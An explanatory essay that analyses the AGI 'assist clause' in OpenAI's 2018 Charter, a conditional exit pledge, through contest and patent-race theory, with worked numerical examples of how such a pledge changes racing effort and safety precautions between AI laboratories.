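# Promising to quit a race and help the leader: conditional exit pledges in contest theory

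## What a conditional exit pledge promises, and how contests are modelled

A conditional exit pledge is a promise by one contestant in a race to stop competing and help a rival if that rival gets close to the goal first. The contestant that makes the promise is the pledger, and the condition that obliges it to quit is the trigger. The best-known example is a clause in the Charter that OpenAI first published in April 2018 (Willison 2026). The race is towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), which the Charter defines as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work.

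Whether such a promise makes a race safer depends partly on one company's wording and partly on how contestants behave when prizes and rivals change. Economists have studied this behaviour for decades in lobbying, sport and patents, and their models use only a few simple ideas.

### The 2018 clause

OpenAI wrote the clause because it feared that the last stretch of work on AGI might become a race "without time for adequate safety precautions". It committed that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" comes close to building AGI before OpenAI does, OpenAI will "stop competing with and start assisting this project". It left the specifics to "case-by-case agreements" but suggested what a typical trigger might be.

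The promise covers only rivals that are value-aligned and safety-conscious. If a project that OpenAI considered reckless were a month from the goal, OpenAI could keep racing it without breaking the promise. The Charter includes no test for either quality and doesn't specify who decides whether a project qualifies.

The trigger requires another project to come close to AGI, and to do so "before we do". The Charter gives "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years" as an example of what might count as close. Those odds alone cannot settle whether the pledge applies, because two projects can both have them.

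The pledge gives little detail about the exit itself. OpenAI would stop competing with "this project", which is a weaker promise than leaving the field. A company might count as having stopped if it halted its largest training runs but kept selling products, or if it closed its AGI research altogether.

The assistance is just as undefined, and could mean staff, computing hardware, money or unpublished research. In a later statement of its plans, OpenAI described the clause as being about "assisting other organizations to advance safety instead of racing with them". This can be read as narrower than the Charter, since helping with safety differs from helping with the project. Engineers and chips would probably help the rival reach the goal sooner, while safety testers might slow it down.

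Felstead, a lawyer who calls this passage the "Assist Clause", points out in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) that OpenAI could stop competing without a rival's agreement, but would presumably need the rival's consent to assist it. Such an agreement between competitors could violate American antitrust law.

In its Charter, OpenAI wrote that it would consider its mission fulfilled "if our work aids others" to achieve the same outcome, which suggests that it places some value on finishing second. It also wrote that it "must be on the cutting edge" of AI capabilities, so it intends to stay at the front until it quits. The Charter is the company's own statement of principle and has no legal force. *Our principles* (Altman, 2026), a newer statement by OpenAI's chief executive, omits the promise.

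### Pauses, mergers and slowdowns

A pause is another way to cool a race, but it stops work for a time, usually because of a danger and regardless of who is ahead. Felstead describes a scheme by Alaga and Schuett in which developers test their models for dangerous capabilities. If a model fails, its developer stops training it, and the other developers, once notified, stop work on similar models. Everyone resumes when certain safety thresholds are reached. Under an exit pledge, one contestant stops while another carries on, and the one that stops has no date for coming back. Felstead counts the Charter's clause as "a form of voluntary pausing", which fits the stopping but leaves out the pledge's distinctive feature, that the pledger's effort may go to the other side.

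In a merger, two contestants who know each other agree to pool their assets and usually the prize as well. A pledger makes its promise years ahead, to a rival it cannot yet name, and the Charter does not specify what OpenAI would get in return. An agreement reached after the trigger could still closely resemble a merger.

In a slowdown, everyone stays in the race but moves less quickly. This requires several contestants to act together, whereas one contestant can make an exit pledge alone, which is a large part of the pledge's appeal. OpenAI discusses slowdowns separately from its clause about assisting others, writing elsewhere in the same statement that "coordination among AGI efforts to slow down at critical junctures will likely be important". The company has also continued to talk publicly about slowing down for longer than it did about exiting. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI now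 says "entirely automating everything is not the future we want"* (2026), Altman and OpenAI's chief researcher, Jakub Pachocki, proposed an international organisation that could slow frontier development when needed.

### Contests, prizes and best responses

Economists call a competition a contest when each side spends effort it cannot recover to raise its chance of winning a prize. Two parties buying advertisements before an election are in a contest, since the loser does not get its money back. *The theory of contests*, Corchón's survey of the field, opens with this example.

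A contest success function turns contestants' efforts into chances of winning. The usual one goes back to the economist Gordon Tullock, and in its simplest form a contestant's chance is its own effort divided by the total effort of all contestants. A party that spends 3 million against a rival's 1 million has a three-in-four chance of winning. A contestant's payoff is the value of the prize times its chance of winning, minus the cost of its effort.

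This function also determines how the chances change when a contestant withdraws. If three laboratories put in efforts of 6, 3 and 1, their chances are 60%, 30% and 10%. If the second quits and the others change nothing, the remaining chances rise in proportion, to 6/7 (86%) and 1/7 (14%). If it quits and puts its whole effort behind the leader, the leader has a 90% chance and the third laboratory still has 10%. Exit alone improves the odds of every remaining contestant, including any the pledger may distrust, whereas assistance directs the benefit to one rival.

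Corchón doubts that proportional rule, with good reason. In his example of a three-team league, one team wins the title half the time but would win it every time if a particular opponent did not play, because its only bad results come against that opponent. Real competitors also hurt some rivals more than others, for instance by hiring from the same pool of staff or chasing the same customers, so a withdrawal can change the relative odds of those who remain.

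Economists first drop the other assumption, that nobody adjusts. A contestant's best response is the effort that serves it best, given what the others do. Suppose the prize is worth 100 and Tullock's simple formula applies. If the rival spends 4, the best response is 16. It rises to 25 if the rival spends 25, then falls to 16 against 64 and to zero against 100. The best response is therefore highest when it matches the rival's effort, and lower when one side spends far more than the other. At 25 each, neither side can gain by changing its effort, which economists call a Nash equilibrium.

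These numbers depend on the prize spread, which is the prize for coming first minus the prize for coming second. In the simple model, two equal contestants each spend a quarter of the spread. If the winner gets 100 and the loser gets nothing, each spends 25. If the loser gets 40, the spread is 60 and each spends 15. How strongly effort responds to the spread depends on the cost of effort. *Two-Stage Asymmetric Tullock Contests with Cost Shifters and Endogenous Continuation Decision* (2025) models triathletes choosing how hard to race after the swim. It assumes that cost rises with the square of effort, so in an even race the spread has to quadruple for effort to double.

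For a pledger, the value of second place is the assistant's stake, which is what its position is worth once it has quit and is helping the leader, counting money, influence and how much it likes the outcome. A laboratory that took the Charter's mission line literally, and did not mind who built AGI so long as it went well, would value winning only slightly more than coming second to a like-minded rival. Its prize spread would therefore be small, and it would have little reason to hurry.

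The plain contest also makes the pledge look odd. *Guiding Worker Self-Selection in Crowdsourcing Contests* (2026) uses a general version of Tullock's model in which at least two contestants always remain active. Intuitively, a lone contestant could win with a token effort, which a rival could challenge with little effort. In a two-way race of this sort, neither side would choose to quit so long as it prefers winning to losing. The pledger promises something the model never predicts, so the reason has to come from outside the model, such as a large stake for the assistant or fear of what the race itself may cause.

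### Races over time

Tullock's formula does not include time, so economists model contests over time as patent races, in which the first contestant to finish a discovery takes the prize. Each contestant has a success rate per unit of time, or hazard rate, which rises with effort. A firm with a rate of 0.1 a year has roughly a one-in-ten chance of success in any given year and takes ten years on average to succeed.

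*Loury (1979)* (2010), a set of study notes on a classic article by the economist G. C. Loury, links the two models. A firm's chance of having won by a given date is its share of the total success rate times the chance that at least one firm has succeeded by then. That share is Tullock's formula with success rates in place of efforts.

The Charter's suggested trigger is a better-than-even chance of success within two years. A project with a constant success rate has that chance if its rate is above about 0.35 a year. If the leader's rate is 0.4 and the pledger's is 0.1, the chance that at least one of them succeeds within two years is 63%. The leader accounts for four fifths of the total rate, so its chance of succeeding first within that time is 51%, just enough to meet the trigger.

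If a firm's rate of success is constant, it is no nearer to success after five years of work than on its first day, so a firm can be ahead only in the sense of trying harder or being more able. A promise that depends on a rival coming close to success needs a model in which progress accumulates. *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* models a firm's rate as depending on its accumulated experience. In one version, if both firms would lose money by racing until the discovery, an arbitrarily small head start is enough to keep the follower out. The follower gives up without a pledge because continuing would be unprofitable, so a pledge can make a difference only where the follower would otherwise have stayed.

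### Two ways to shorten a race

People who hope a pledge would shorten the race may mean that the rivalry would end sooner or that the technology would arrive sooner. A pledge could hasten one and delay the other.

Suppose again that the leader's rate is 0.4 and the pledger's is 0.1. If the pledger quits without helping, the rivalry ends immediately, but the chance of AGI within two years falls from 63% to 55%, since only one laboratory is still trying. If the pledger's whole rate passes to the leader, the chance returns to 63%. If the two teams achieve more together than apart, the chance rises above 63%, and AGI tends to come earlier than it would have under competition. Whether an exit-and-assist promise delays AGI or brings it forward therefore depends on how useful the help is, and on whether it goes into capabilities at all.

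Contestants also change their effort when the rivalry ends, and here the prize for losing turns out to matter. Doraszelski (2008), in *Rent Dissipation in R&D Races*, compared two identical firms that race each other with the same two firms choosing their research effort jointly, to maximise their combined payoff. He did this once for a case where the loser gets nothing and once for a case where the loser can copy the discovery at once and for free. The average waits that follow from his success rates are these:

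| What the loser gets | Firms race each other | Firms act jointly |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 3.0 years | 5.9 years |
| The same as the winner | 6.9 years | 3.9 years |

When the loser gets nothing, each firm's extra spending lowers the other's prospects, and neither counts that harm. Both overspend, and each firm's discovery rate is 0.167 a year. Acting jointly, they count the harm and the rate falls to 0.085, which nearly doubles the wait. When the loser can copy the discovery for free, each firm would like the other to pay for it, so both underspend and the rate is 0.073. Acting jointly, they count the benefit to both and the rate rises to 0.129. Doraszelski's exact condition is that firms spend more than is best for them jointly when the loser's payoff is below the value of still being in the race, and less when it is above that value.

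The joint case represents a merger fairly well but an exit pledge less closely. Doraszelski's joint firms cooperate from the start and keep both laboratories running, whereas a pledger would join late and its rival would keep the prize. His model also leaves out the risk of accidents, so a longer wait has no safety value in it. His figures are examples chosen to show the direction of an effect, so they can't be used to estimate dates for AGI.

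OpenAI feared that a race would leave too little time for precautions. Exit and assistance complicate the Charter's reasoning because they may affect that time in opposite ways. When a close competitor exits, a leader with nobody else close behind can test for longer. But if the competitor also contributes engineers and computing power, AGI could arrive sooner, and the time for precautions would then depend on whether the leader chose to take it.

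### Four views of the pledge

Advocates of the pledge argue that it calms the last stage of a race, because a trailing contestant that will quit has less reason to cut corners and a leader that expects help has less reason to rush. Some critics suspect that it makes rivals race harder to get ahead, since the first contestant to reach the trigger gains both a competitor's exit and its help. Others expect the pledge to be broken because it is not self-enforcing: when the time came, the pledger would itself be close to an enormous prize and would no longer want to keep its promise. Still others argue that the pledge would never take effect, because contestants who each believe they are ahead, or who doubt the other's values, will not agree that the trigger has been met.

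## The case that the pledge calms the last stage of a race

Supporters of the pledge start from the common result in the theory of races that contestants try hardest when they are level and near the finish. If contestants can also speed up by skipping precautions, that stretch is the most dangerous part of the race. A contestant who has made the pledge will not compete in it, so the leader can finish without a close pursuer.

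### Why effort peaks when rivals are level

The result depends on luck playing some part in research. Harris and Vickers (1985), in *Perfect Equilibrium in a Model of a Race*, studied two players whose spending moves them towards the finish without luck. The winner often behaves exactly as if it had no rival, and any effect the rival does have on it is limited to the first stage. Both players can foresee who will win, so the loser has no reason to keep spending. Such a race has no fierce last stage, so a pledge would change nothing.

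A laggard can catch up through luck. Harris and Vickers (1987), in *Racing with Uncertainty*, found that the leader tries harder than the follower and that efforts rise as the gap between them narrows. In the model in *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races*, a follower drops out once it has no hope of becoming the favourite, however good its chance of winning might otherwise look.

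Competition need not be fiercest near the finish, however. *On the Trail of Lost Pennies* (Hammond, 2022) analyses a tug-of-war in which two players pay to move a counter towards their own end, with Tullock's formula setting each player's chance of winning a turn. Both players stake heavily around one point on the track, which Hammond calls the battlefield. Away from it both spend less, and the losing player's spending falls much faster. The track is endless, and the battlefield can lie anywhere on it. If two laboratories competed hardest years before AGI was close, the Charter's pledge would take effect only after the most intense competition had ended.

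Grossman and Shapiro (1985), in *Dynamic R&D Competition*, gave the simplest form of the argument. Two firms must each complete two equally difficult steps, and each knows immediately when the other completes one. When one firm is a step ahead, it works harder than the laggard. If the laggard catches up, both firms increase their effort, because the former leader has more to lose than before and the former laggard has more to win.

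Each firm also works harder when the other does. A rival's effort lowers the value of a firm's present position, so the firm gains more by succeeding and speeds up. In Tullock's contest, by contrast, a contestant eventually gives up if its rival spends enough. In Grossman and Shapiro's race the two firms always spend more than would be best for them jointly, and the excess falls when one of them leaves.

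The pattern is different in Doraszelski's *An R&D race with knowledge accumulation* (2003), where past research keeps adding to a firm's chance of success. A firm with a large stock of knowledge can ease off, and the follower eventually works harder than the leader. Total spending is not necessarily highest when the firms are level. Doraszelski's example is the Human Genome Project, which sped up and moved its target date earlier after Celera Genomics challenged it in 1998.

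That weakens the claim about level rivals, but it may strengthen the case for the pledge. If the trailing contestant is the one sprinting, its exit removes the larger effort. It may also remove the riskier conduct. In the experiment in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), players who were behind chose the unsafe option more often than players who were ahead.

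### The last stage in numbers

A small example using Grossman and Shapiro's equations shows how much difference a laggard's exit can make. The numbers are illustrative and don't come from any published study.

The prize is 100 and the discount rate is 5% a year, so firms value a payoff a year away about 5% less than the same payoff today. A firm that wants a success rate of x a year pays 50x² a year, or x²/2 as a share of the prize, so doubling the rate quadruples the annual cost.

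Suppose first that both firms are on the last step. A firm's position has a value V, which satisfies

0.05V = x(100 − V) − yV − 50x²

where y is the rival's success rate. The left side is the yearly return that an investor would want on an asset worth V. On the right are the chance of winning times the gain, minus the chance that the rival wins times the loss, minus the cost of research. The firm does best when the cost of a little more speed equals what success would add:

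100x = 100 − V

Level firms choose the same speed, so y = x. The two equations then give a speed of 0.68 and a value of 32 for each firm.

Now put one firm a step ahead. Call the value of the leader's position L and that of the laggard's F. If the laggard completes its step, the firms are level and each position is worth 32, so

0.05L = x(100 − L) − y(L − 32) − 50x², with 100x = 100 − L

0.05F = y(32 − F) − xF − 50y², with 100y = 32 − F

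The leader runs at 0.43 and its position is worth 57, while the laggard runs at 0.25 and its position is worth 7. The laggard is slower because its next success would only put it in an expensive level race, whereas the leader's next success would win the prize.

If the laggard quits, its terms drop out of the leader's equation:

0.05L = x(100 − L) − 50x², with 100x = 100 − L

The leader slows to 0.27, and the value of its position rises to 73. If the pledger also helps and this halves the leader's costs, the cost of running at speed x falls from 50x² to 25x², and the marginal cost falls from 100x to 50x. The leader then runs at 0.40, and its position is worth 80.

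| Situation | Success rate a year | Value of position | Joint spending a year | Expected time to finish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both on the last step | 0.68 each | 32 each | 47 | 0.7 years |
| Leader one step ahead | 0.43 and 0.25 | 57 and 7 | 12 | 1.7 years |
| Laggard quits | 0.27 | 73 | 4 | 3.7 years |
| Laggard quits and halves the leader's costs | 0.40 | 80 | 4 | 2.5 years |

When the leader is one step ahead, the laggard has a 37% chance of drawing level before the leader finishes. The two firms would then spend at a rate of almost half the prize a year. The pledge prevents this, and it also slows the leader, which no longer has to fear losing its lead. The expected wait rises by two years, the kind of time OpenAI was worried about losing. Help that cuts the leader's costs shortens the wait by 1.2 years, but the finish still comes later than it would have in the race.

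The firms also gain jointly. The lone leader's position is worth 73, compared with 64 for the two positions together, and help raises the gap from 9 to 16 if it costs the pledger nothing. The laggard gives up a position worth 7, so an assistant's stake worth a little more than 7 would leave it no worse off.

Grossman and Shapiro examined a policy that resembles a trigger, in which a government grants a patent to the firm that completes the first step and the other firm must leave the race. In their simulations this usually raised the firms' joint profits from that point on, but not when the discount rate was high or extra speed was very expensive, because running two laboratories was then too useful to give up. Such a rule also makes the first step more valuable to win, and critics of the pledge build on that point.

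### When contestants race by cutting precautions

In these models, firms race by spending money, and overspending harms nobody. Laboratories can also go faster by sacrificing safety. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that developers who delay a release for more testing risk losing market share to less cautious competitors.

*Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models this trade. Several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability, drawn at random between zero and a maximum μ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. Its AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster for everyone.

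A team gets 1 if it wins and its AI works, and 0 if there is a disaster. If another team succeeds, the first team gets 1 − e, where e is a number called enmity. At an enmity of 0, a team does not mind who wins, and at 1, it finds a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose every team knows every other team's capability, and the leader is ahead of the second team by Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the second team can overtake it only by cutting its own safety to just below s − Δ, for an expected payoff of about s − Δ. If it lets the leader win, its expected payoff is s(1 − e). It stays back as long as s is no more than Δ/e, so the leader sets s to Δ/e, or chooses full safety if Δ/e is above 1.

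How much the second team minds losing limits how careful the leader can be. With a gap of 0.2 and full enmity, the leader's safety is 0.2, which means an 80% chance of disaster. If the second team's enmity is 0.5, the leader can raise its safety to 0.4. At an enmity of 0.2 or less, it can take every precaution and still win.

The chance of disaster also depends on what the teams know. When no team knows any capability, including its own, the chance is 1 − μ/(en), where n is the number of teams, or zero if μ is at least en. The following figures come from this formula and the model's corresponding ones for better-informed teams, with μ set to 1:

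| Teams and enmity | No capabilities known | Each team knows its own | All capabilities known |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five teams, enmity 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| Two teams, enmity 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Five teams, enmity 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| Two teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

These percentages describe an invented race, so only the direction of the changes matters. Fewer teams and less enmity both reduce the risk in every column. However, Armstrong and colleagues found that adding teams makes disaster less likely if teams know only their own capability and capability matters much more than risk-taking. This is because, with more teams, the winner is less likely to be a weak team that took chances.

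An exit pledge reduces both the number of teams and the pledger's enmity. Enmity falls as the pledger's stake in the winner's success rises. If winning is worth 100 and helping the winner is worth 30, the pledger's enmity is 0.7, but if helping is worth 80, it is 0.2. A leader that knows the pledger's stake is high can take more precautions even before the pledger quits.

The pledge's trigger requires contestants to know roughly how close each of them is, and in the table, knowing each other's capabilities never lowers the risk. With two teams of full enmity, it raises the risk from 50% to 67%. In a two-team race, the exit more than offsets this, because the remaining team has no rival and so no reason to skimp on safety. If other teams remain, the leader still has to guard against the next closest.

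Later work supports parts of this argument. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety. When the same resources are spread over more firms, a larger share goes into speed and the risk of catastrophe rises, which favours an exit. The results give less support to assistance. Giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, and whether it also makes AGI more dangerous depends on the size of the market.

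In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) modelled two states that can either race towards superintelligence or pause. They assumed that racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe. In their model, the temptation to cut corners is greatest when the two states are nearly level, and a mutual pause is easier to sustain when the winner gains a smaller advantage. They also describe a case where the leader would rather pause but the laggard races on, hoping to overtake it. A laggard bound by a pledge would not exploit the pause.

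The same difficulty appears in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), where two firms choose how fast to develop while safety research advances at a steady rate. Once the more advanced firm gets ahead of safety, both face a disaster hazard, the chance per unit of time of a catastrophe that ends their profits. In the paper's pacing equilibrium, the leader races to a chosen distance beyond safety, then pauses until either safety or the follower catches up. The follower races throughout. If the follower had quit, the leader could pause until safety caught up.

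### What an unchallenged leader does with the time

The pledge gives the leader time but does not oblige it to spend that time on precautions. In the worked example, the lone leader slows down only because going faster costs more, and its extra two years include no safety testing unless it chooses to pay for some.

The extra time also depends on the leader's patience. At a discount rate of 20% instead of 5%, the same equations give an expected wait of 1.5 years if the laggard keeps racing and 2.2 years if it quits. If the pledger also halves the leader's costs, the wait is 1.4 years, so AGI arrives slightly sooner than in the race. With that help, the wait is the same as in the race at a discount rate of about 15%. A leader under pressure from investors, or one that expects new competitors, might well be that impatient.

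Armstrong and colleagues avoid the problem by assuming that the only drawback of precautions is falling behind in the race, so a lone team in their model takes all of them. Real testing also takes staff and delays revenue, even when a team has no rivals.

In other models, a lone firm still faces some pressure to race. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) divides the push to race into a contest part, impatience, and the harm that each laboratory's risk does to others. A rival's exit removes the contest part, but an impatient leader remains impatient and still has little reason to consider harm to people outside the company.

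In *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), two firms advance a technology whose development may destroy the industry at any moment, and each must decide when to stop for good. Competing firms always take the technology at least as far as a monopolist would, which supports the pledge. The monopolist stops when the percentage gain in its profits from going further no longer exceeds the hazard. That point is best for the monopolist, but it may be well past the point that is best for the public.

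How much an exit helps in that model depends on how the rival affects the leader's profits. If firms share a market according to how advanced they are, a firm far ahead has little left to gain and stops earlier than a firm level with its rival, which still has half the market to win. If the rival's progress doesn't change the percentage gain from advancing, a monopolist and two competitors stop at the same point, so the exit achieves nothing. In this comparison, the monopolist's rival also has no technology at all, but a pledger that halted its training runs and kept selling products would still take customers, which could give the leader a reason to go further.

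A lone firm may not want to stop. Suppose the model in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* had no rival, and full-speed development raised profits by, say, 10% a year while safety advanced half as fast. Keeping pace with safety would then mean profit growth of 5%. The firm would do better by racing forever than by keeping pace if the disaster hazard were below 5% a year, because it weighs the hazard only against its own profits. Fudenberg and Koh note that restraint would be easier to sustain if firms counted any of society's losses. In their model, a pause also does not remove the danger immediately, since systems already ahead of safety remain risky until safety catches up.

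OpenAI capped its shareholders' returns so that it would not be tempted to "capture value without bound" and deploy something catastrophic. It described the cap in the same statement where it repeated the clause about assisting others, but the clause places no such cap on the rival that OpenAI would be helping.

Supporters can reply that the promise covers only value-aligned, safety-conscious projects, so the unchallenged leader should use the time well. This argument depends heavily on choosing the right leader. The pledger could also use its help as leverage, for example by offering safety staff before engineers or by releasing computing power only as the leader passes agreed tests.

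Some theoretical work supports tying help to conduct. Han, Pereira and colleagues (2020), in *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives*, modelled races in which safe teams can give up some of their own speed to speed up other teams that behaved safely in the previous round. A team that starts cutting corners therefore loses the help. In several scenarios these rewards kept development safe while also making it faster. The agreements that the Charter leaves for later could include such a condition, if the leader wanted the help enough to accept it.

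## The case that the pledge makes rivals race harder to get ahead

A laboratory that announces its pledge years before anyone has taken the lead makes the lead worth more to its rivals, because whoever wins it will also gain the laboratory's exit and help. The argument that the pledge calms the race leaves out this effect because it starts with one contestant already a step ahead.

In effect the pledge moves the finish line earlier. If the trigger is a better-than-even chance of AGI within two years, a rival has to worry about the pledger only until the rival reaches those odds, which could be well before anyone builds AGI. In Grossman and Shapiro's model, an early patent usually raised the two firms' joint profits, but that comparison starts at the award and leaves out whatever the firms spent to win the first step.

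### Awards made before the work is finished

Real patents often work this way. A drug company can patent a compound before it has shown that the drug is safe and effective. *Optimal Rules for Patent Races* (Judd, Schmedders and Yeltekin, 2002) models this with two firms that must each complete five or ten stages of research. An authority picks one stage as the point of award. The first firm to reach it wins the exclusive right to continue, and the other leaves with nothing. The winner collects its prize only after completing the remaining stages alone.

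In the sample race, the award comes at the third of five stages, and one firm's research costs twice as much as the other's. The higher-cost firm starts with an effort of only 0.02 in the model's units, but after a lucky early success its effort jumps to 0.37. The lower-cost firm also works harder to stay in the race, and twice draws level. Both reach the third stage at the same moment, and the higher-cost firm wins the award on a coin toss. It then cuts its effort sharply because nobody is chasing it any more.

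The sample race gives evidence for both sides of the argument about the pledge, because the firms race hard before the award and the winner slows down after it. Judd and colleagues also proved that a lone firm never lowers its effort as it completes further stages, since the prize gets nearer. The winner's effort is therefore lowest just after the exit and may rise towards the finish, when OpenAI feared there would be too little time for precautions.

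The stage at which the award is made matters most when the firms are fairly well matched. If one firm's costs are more than about fifteen times the other's, the weaker firm hardly competes and the award stage makes almost no difference. With a smaller gap, an early award keeps the weaker firm trying, because it needs only a short run of luck to win. The authority sometimes moves the award to an earlier stage for this reason. A pledge with an early trigger could likewise encourage laboratories that have little hope of building AGI first but some hope of reaching the trigger first. It would also raise the chance that the laboratory receiving the help was merely lucky.

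Economists have also studied how much control the winner of one discovery should have over the next. *Two-Stage Patent Races and Patent Policy* (Denicolò, 2000) compares three legal regimes. In the strictest, nobody can patent the second invention, and anyone who uses it infringes the first patent, so the first winner controls both. Denicolò found that this regime always leads to too little investment in the second invention, and that strong protection becomes less attractive when the first invention is more profitable and easier to make. Being first to the edge of AGI is already very profitable, so by this reasoning it needs no extra reward.

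However, stronger protection can also reduce effort in the first stage. Platikanova (2005), *Patent Protection of Basic Research in Cumulative Innovation*, models research firms that race to make a basic discovery and different firms that then race to turn it into a product. As protection of the discovery grows, investment in basic research first rises and then falls, while investment in the product falls throughout. Investment in basic research presumably falls because the discovery earns money only through a share of the product's profits, and a right that deters product development leaves little profit to share.

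These models only partly resemble the pledge. Unlike a patent, which shuts out whichever firm loses, the pledge binds only the contestant that made it. That contestant also keeps a stake as the leader's assistant, whereas the loser of a patent race gets nothing. The size of this stake largely determines whether the pledge makes rivals race harder.

### The race to the trigger in numbers

The last-stage example can be extended to include the race leading up to it, again with illustrative numbers that come from no published study. The trigger is the moment when one contestant reaches the last step while the other is one step behind. Before that, two equal contestants each choose an effort once, at the same time, and Tullock's simplest formula gives each one's chance of reaching the last step first.

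The prizes in this earlier contest are the last-stage values already calculated. Without a pledge, the leader's position is worth 57 and the laggard's 7. The prize spread is 50 for both contestants, so each spends a quarter of it, 12.5, for a total of 25.

Now one contestant makes the pledge. If the rival reaches the trigger first, the pledger quits and the rival's position is worth 73. If the rival comes second, it keeps racing as a laggard, because it has promised nothing, and its position is worth 7. The rival's spread is 73 minus 7, or 66. The pledger gets 57 if it comes first and the assistant's stake if it comes second, so its spread is 57 minus the stake.

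When two contestants have spreads A and B, the one with spread A spends

A²B/(A + B)²

and the other spends AB²/(A + B)², which makes AB/(A + B) in total. Drugov and Ryvkin (2020), in *Hunting for the discouragement effect in contests*, point out that this total is half the harmonic mean of the two spreads, a kind of average that leans towards the smaller number. A contestant that hardly minds losing can therefore quieten the whole contest, even when its opponent minds a great deal.

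With a stake of 7, the pledger loses nothing by quitting, and its spread is still 50. The rival spends 66² × 50/116² = 16.2, and the pledger spends 12.3. With a stake of 40, the pledger's spread falls to 17, and by the same formula the rival spends 10.7 and the pledger 2.8.

| Case | Rival's spread | Pledger's spread | Rival's effort | Pledger's effort | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No pledge | 50 | 50 | 12.5 | 12.5 | 25 |
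| One pledge, stake 7 | 66 | 50 | 16.2 | 12.3 | 28.4 |
| One pledge, stake 17 | 66 | 40 | 15.5 | 9.4 | 24.9 |
| One pledge, stake 40 | 66 | 17 | 10.7 | 2.8 | 13.5 |
| Both pledge, stake 7 | 66 | 66 | 16.5 | 16.5 | 33 |
| Both pledge, stake 40 | 33 | 33 | 8.25 | 8.25 | 16.5 |

The critics are right when the stake is small. Total effort falls below 25 only if the stake is more than about 17, and the rival's effort falls below 12.5 only if the stake is more than about 35. So the pledge slows the rival only if the pledger values the assistant's position at more than a third of the whole prize and more than half of what leading the race is worth. A laboratory that cared mainly about AGI going well might value it that highly, but one with investors to repay would find it harder to do so.

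The comparison assumes that a contestant without a pledge keeps racing after falling behind, whatever its stake. But one that valued the assistant's position at 40 might well quit without a pledge, in which case the less intense racing would come from its preferences and the pledge would add little.

The pledger's help makes the race only slightly more intense, because removing the pursuer has already raised the value of the lead from 57 to 73. If the help halves the leader's costs, the leader's position is worth 80 and the rival's spread rises to 73. With a stake of 7, the rival then spends 17.6 and total spending is 29.7. The stake needed to bring total spending below 25 rises from 17 to 19.

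If both contestants pledge, whoever comes first gets 73 and whoever comes second gets the stake. Each spends a quarter of the difference, so the total is (73 − stake)/2, which falls below 25 only when the stake exceeds 23. At every stake in the table, two pledges produce more effort than one, because the rival's pledge raises the first contestant's reward for winning from 57 to 73 and restores its incentive to try. This is a reason to worry about the whole industry copying the Charter's clause, unless the laboratories also care about one another's success.

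The exit saves money later, which offsets some of the early spending. With one pledge and a stake of 7, the contestants' combined expected payoff after costs is about 45, compared with 39 without a pledge. All of the gain goes to the rival, whose expected payoff rises from 19.5 to 28.4, while the pledger's falls from 19.5 to 16.3.

### Why a softer opponent can make a rival try more or less

The rival's effort in the table rises and then falls because its best response is hump-shaped. With a spread of 66, the rival's effort peaks at 16.5, when its opponent's effort is also 16.5. If a pledger eases off from 12 to 3, the rival can ease off too, from about 16 to 11. But if the pledger is the stronger contestant and eases off from 40 to 20, a rival that had little hope of winning sees a chance and raises its effort from about 11 to 16.

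When an opponent eases off, a favourite competes less hard and an underdog competes harder. OpenAI's stated intention to stay at the cutting edge matters here because a pledger that is clearly ahead has underdogs for rivals, and they would probably race harder if it eased off at all.

Kirkegaard (2024), in *Log-Supermodular Contests*, showed that this pattern holds for a large family of contests in which luck affects performance, including Tullock's. Both contestants try less when the underdog values winning less, and their efforts move further apart when the favourite becomes stronger. Both effects appear in the worked example. At a stake of 7, the pledge raises only the rival's spread, so the rival's effort rises from 12.5 to 16.2 while the pledger's falls from 12.5 to 12.3. As the stake rises above 7, the pledger cares less about winning and both efforts fall.

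Kirkegaard's result requires luck and effort to combine in the same way for every contestant. In his example of a difference, one product developer is better at unconventional ideas, so that developer's results vary more. When contestants differ like this, a favourite need not ease off when the underdog does. Laboratories that rely on different research methods may well differ in this way.

Drugov and Ryvkin go further and argue that inequality between contestants does not reduce total effort in general. In one of their examples, where effort adds to a contestant's chance of winning instead of entering as a share of the total, total effort rises as the contestants become more unequal. A large stake reduces effort partly through inequality and partly through lower spreads. At a stake of 23, the pledge raises the rival's spread by 16 and lowers the pledger's by 16, leaving their sum unchanged,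 yet total effort in Tullock's contest still falls, to 22.4. Under a different rule for picking the winner, the reduction due to inequality could vanish or reverse.

The example also assumes that both sides choose their efforts at the same time. Laboratories often commit publicly in advance, by ordering chips or building data centres, and an opponent can see this and adjust. Dixit (1987), in *Strategic Behavior in Contests*, found that a favourite who can commit first chooses a higher effort than it would if both moved together, because this leads the underdog to reduce its effort. An underdog who can commit first chooses a lower effort, because the favourite then reduces its effort too.

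Baik and Shogren (2008) define a favourite as a player with a better-than-even chance of winning the simultaneous contest. They note that a favourite's extra effort makes the contest more wasteful for society, but that the contest is less wasteful if the underdog goes first.

If the two sides were equal before, the pledge makes the pledger the underdog in the race to the trigger, so the order of commitment can matter a great deal. With a stake of 7, if the rival commits first, it spends 21.8 and the pledger responds with 11.2, for a total of 33 instead of the 28.4 they spend when both commit at once. If the pledger commits first, it spends 9.5 and the rival responds with 15.5, for a total of 25, the same as with no pledge. When the rival goes first, the stake has to exceed 32 before total effort falls below 25, compared with 7 when the pledger goes first.

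Each contestant's expected payoff is about 4 higher in the quieter order of moves, in which the pledger goes first, so a rival that understood this would wait to see the pledger's plans. It might not be able to wait if a third laboratory was also ordering chips.

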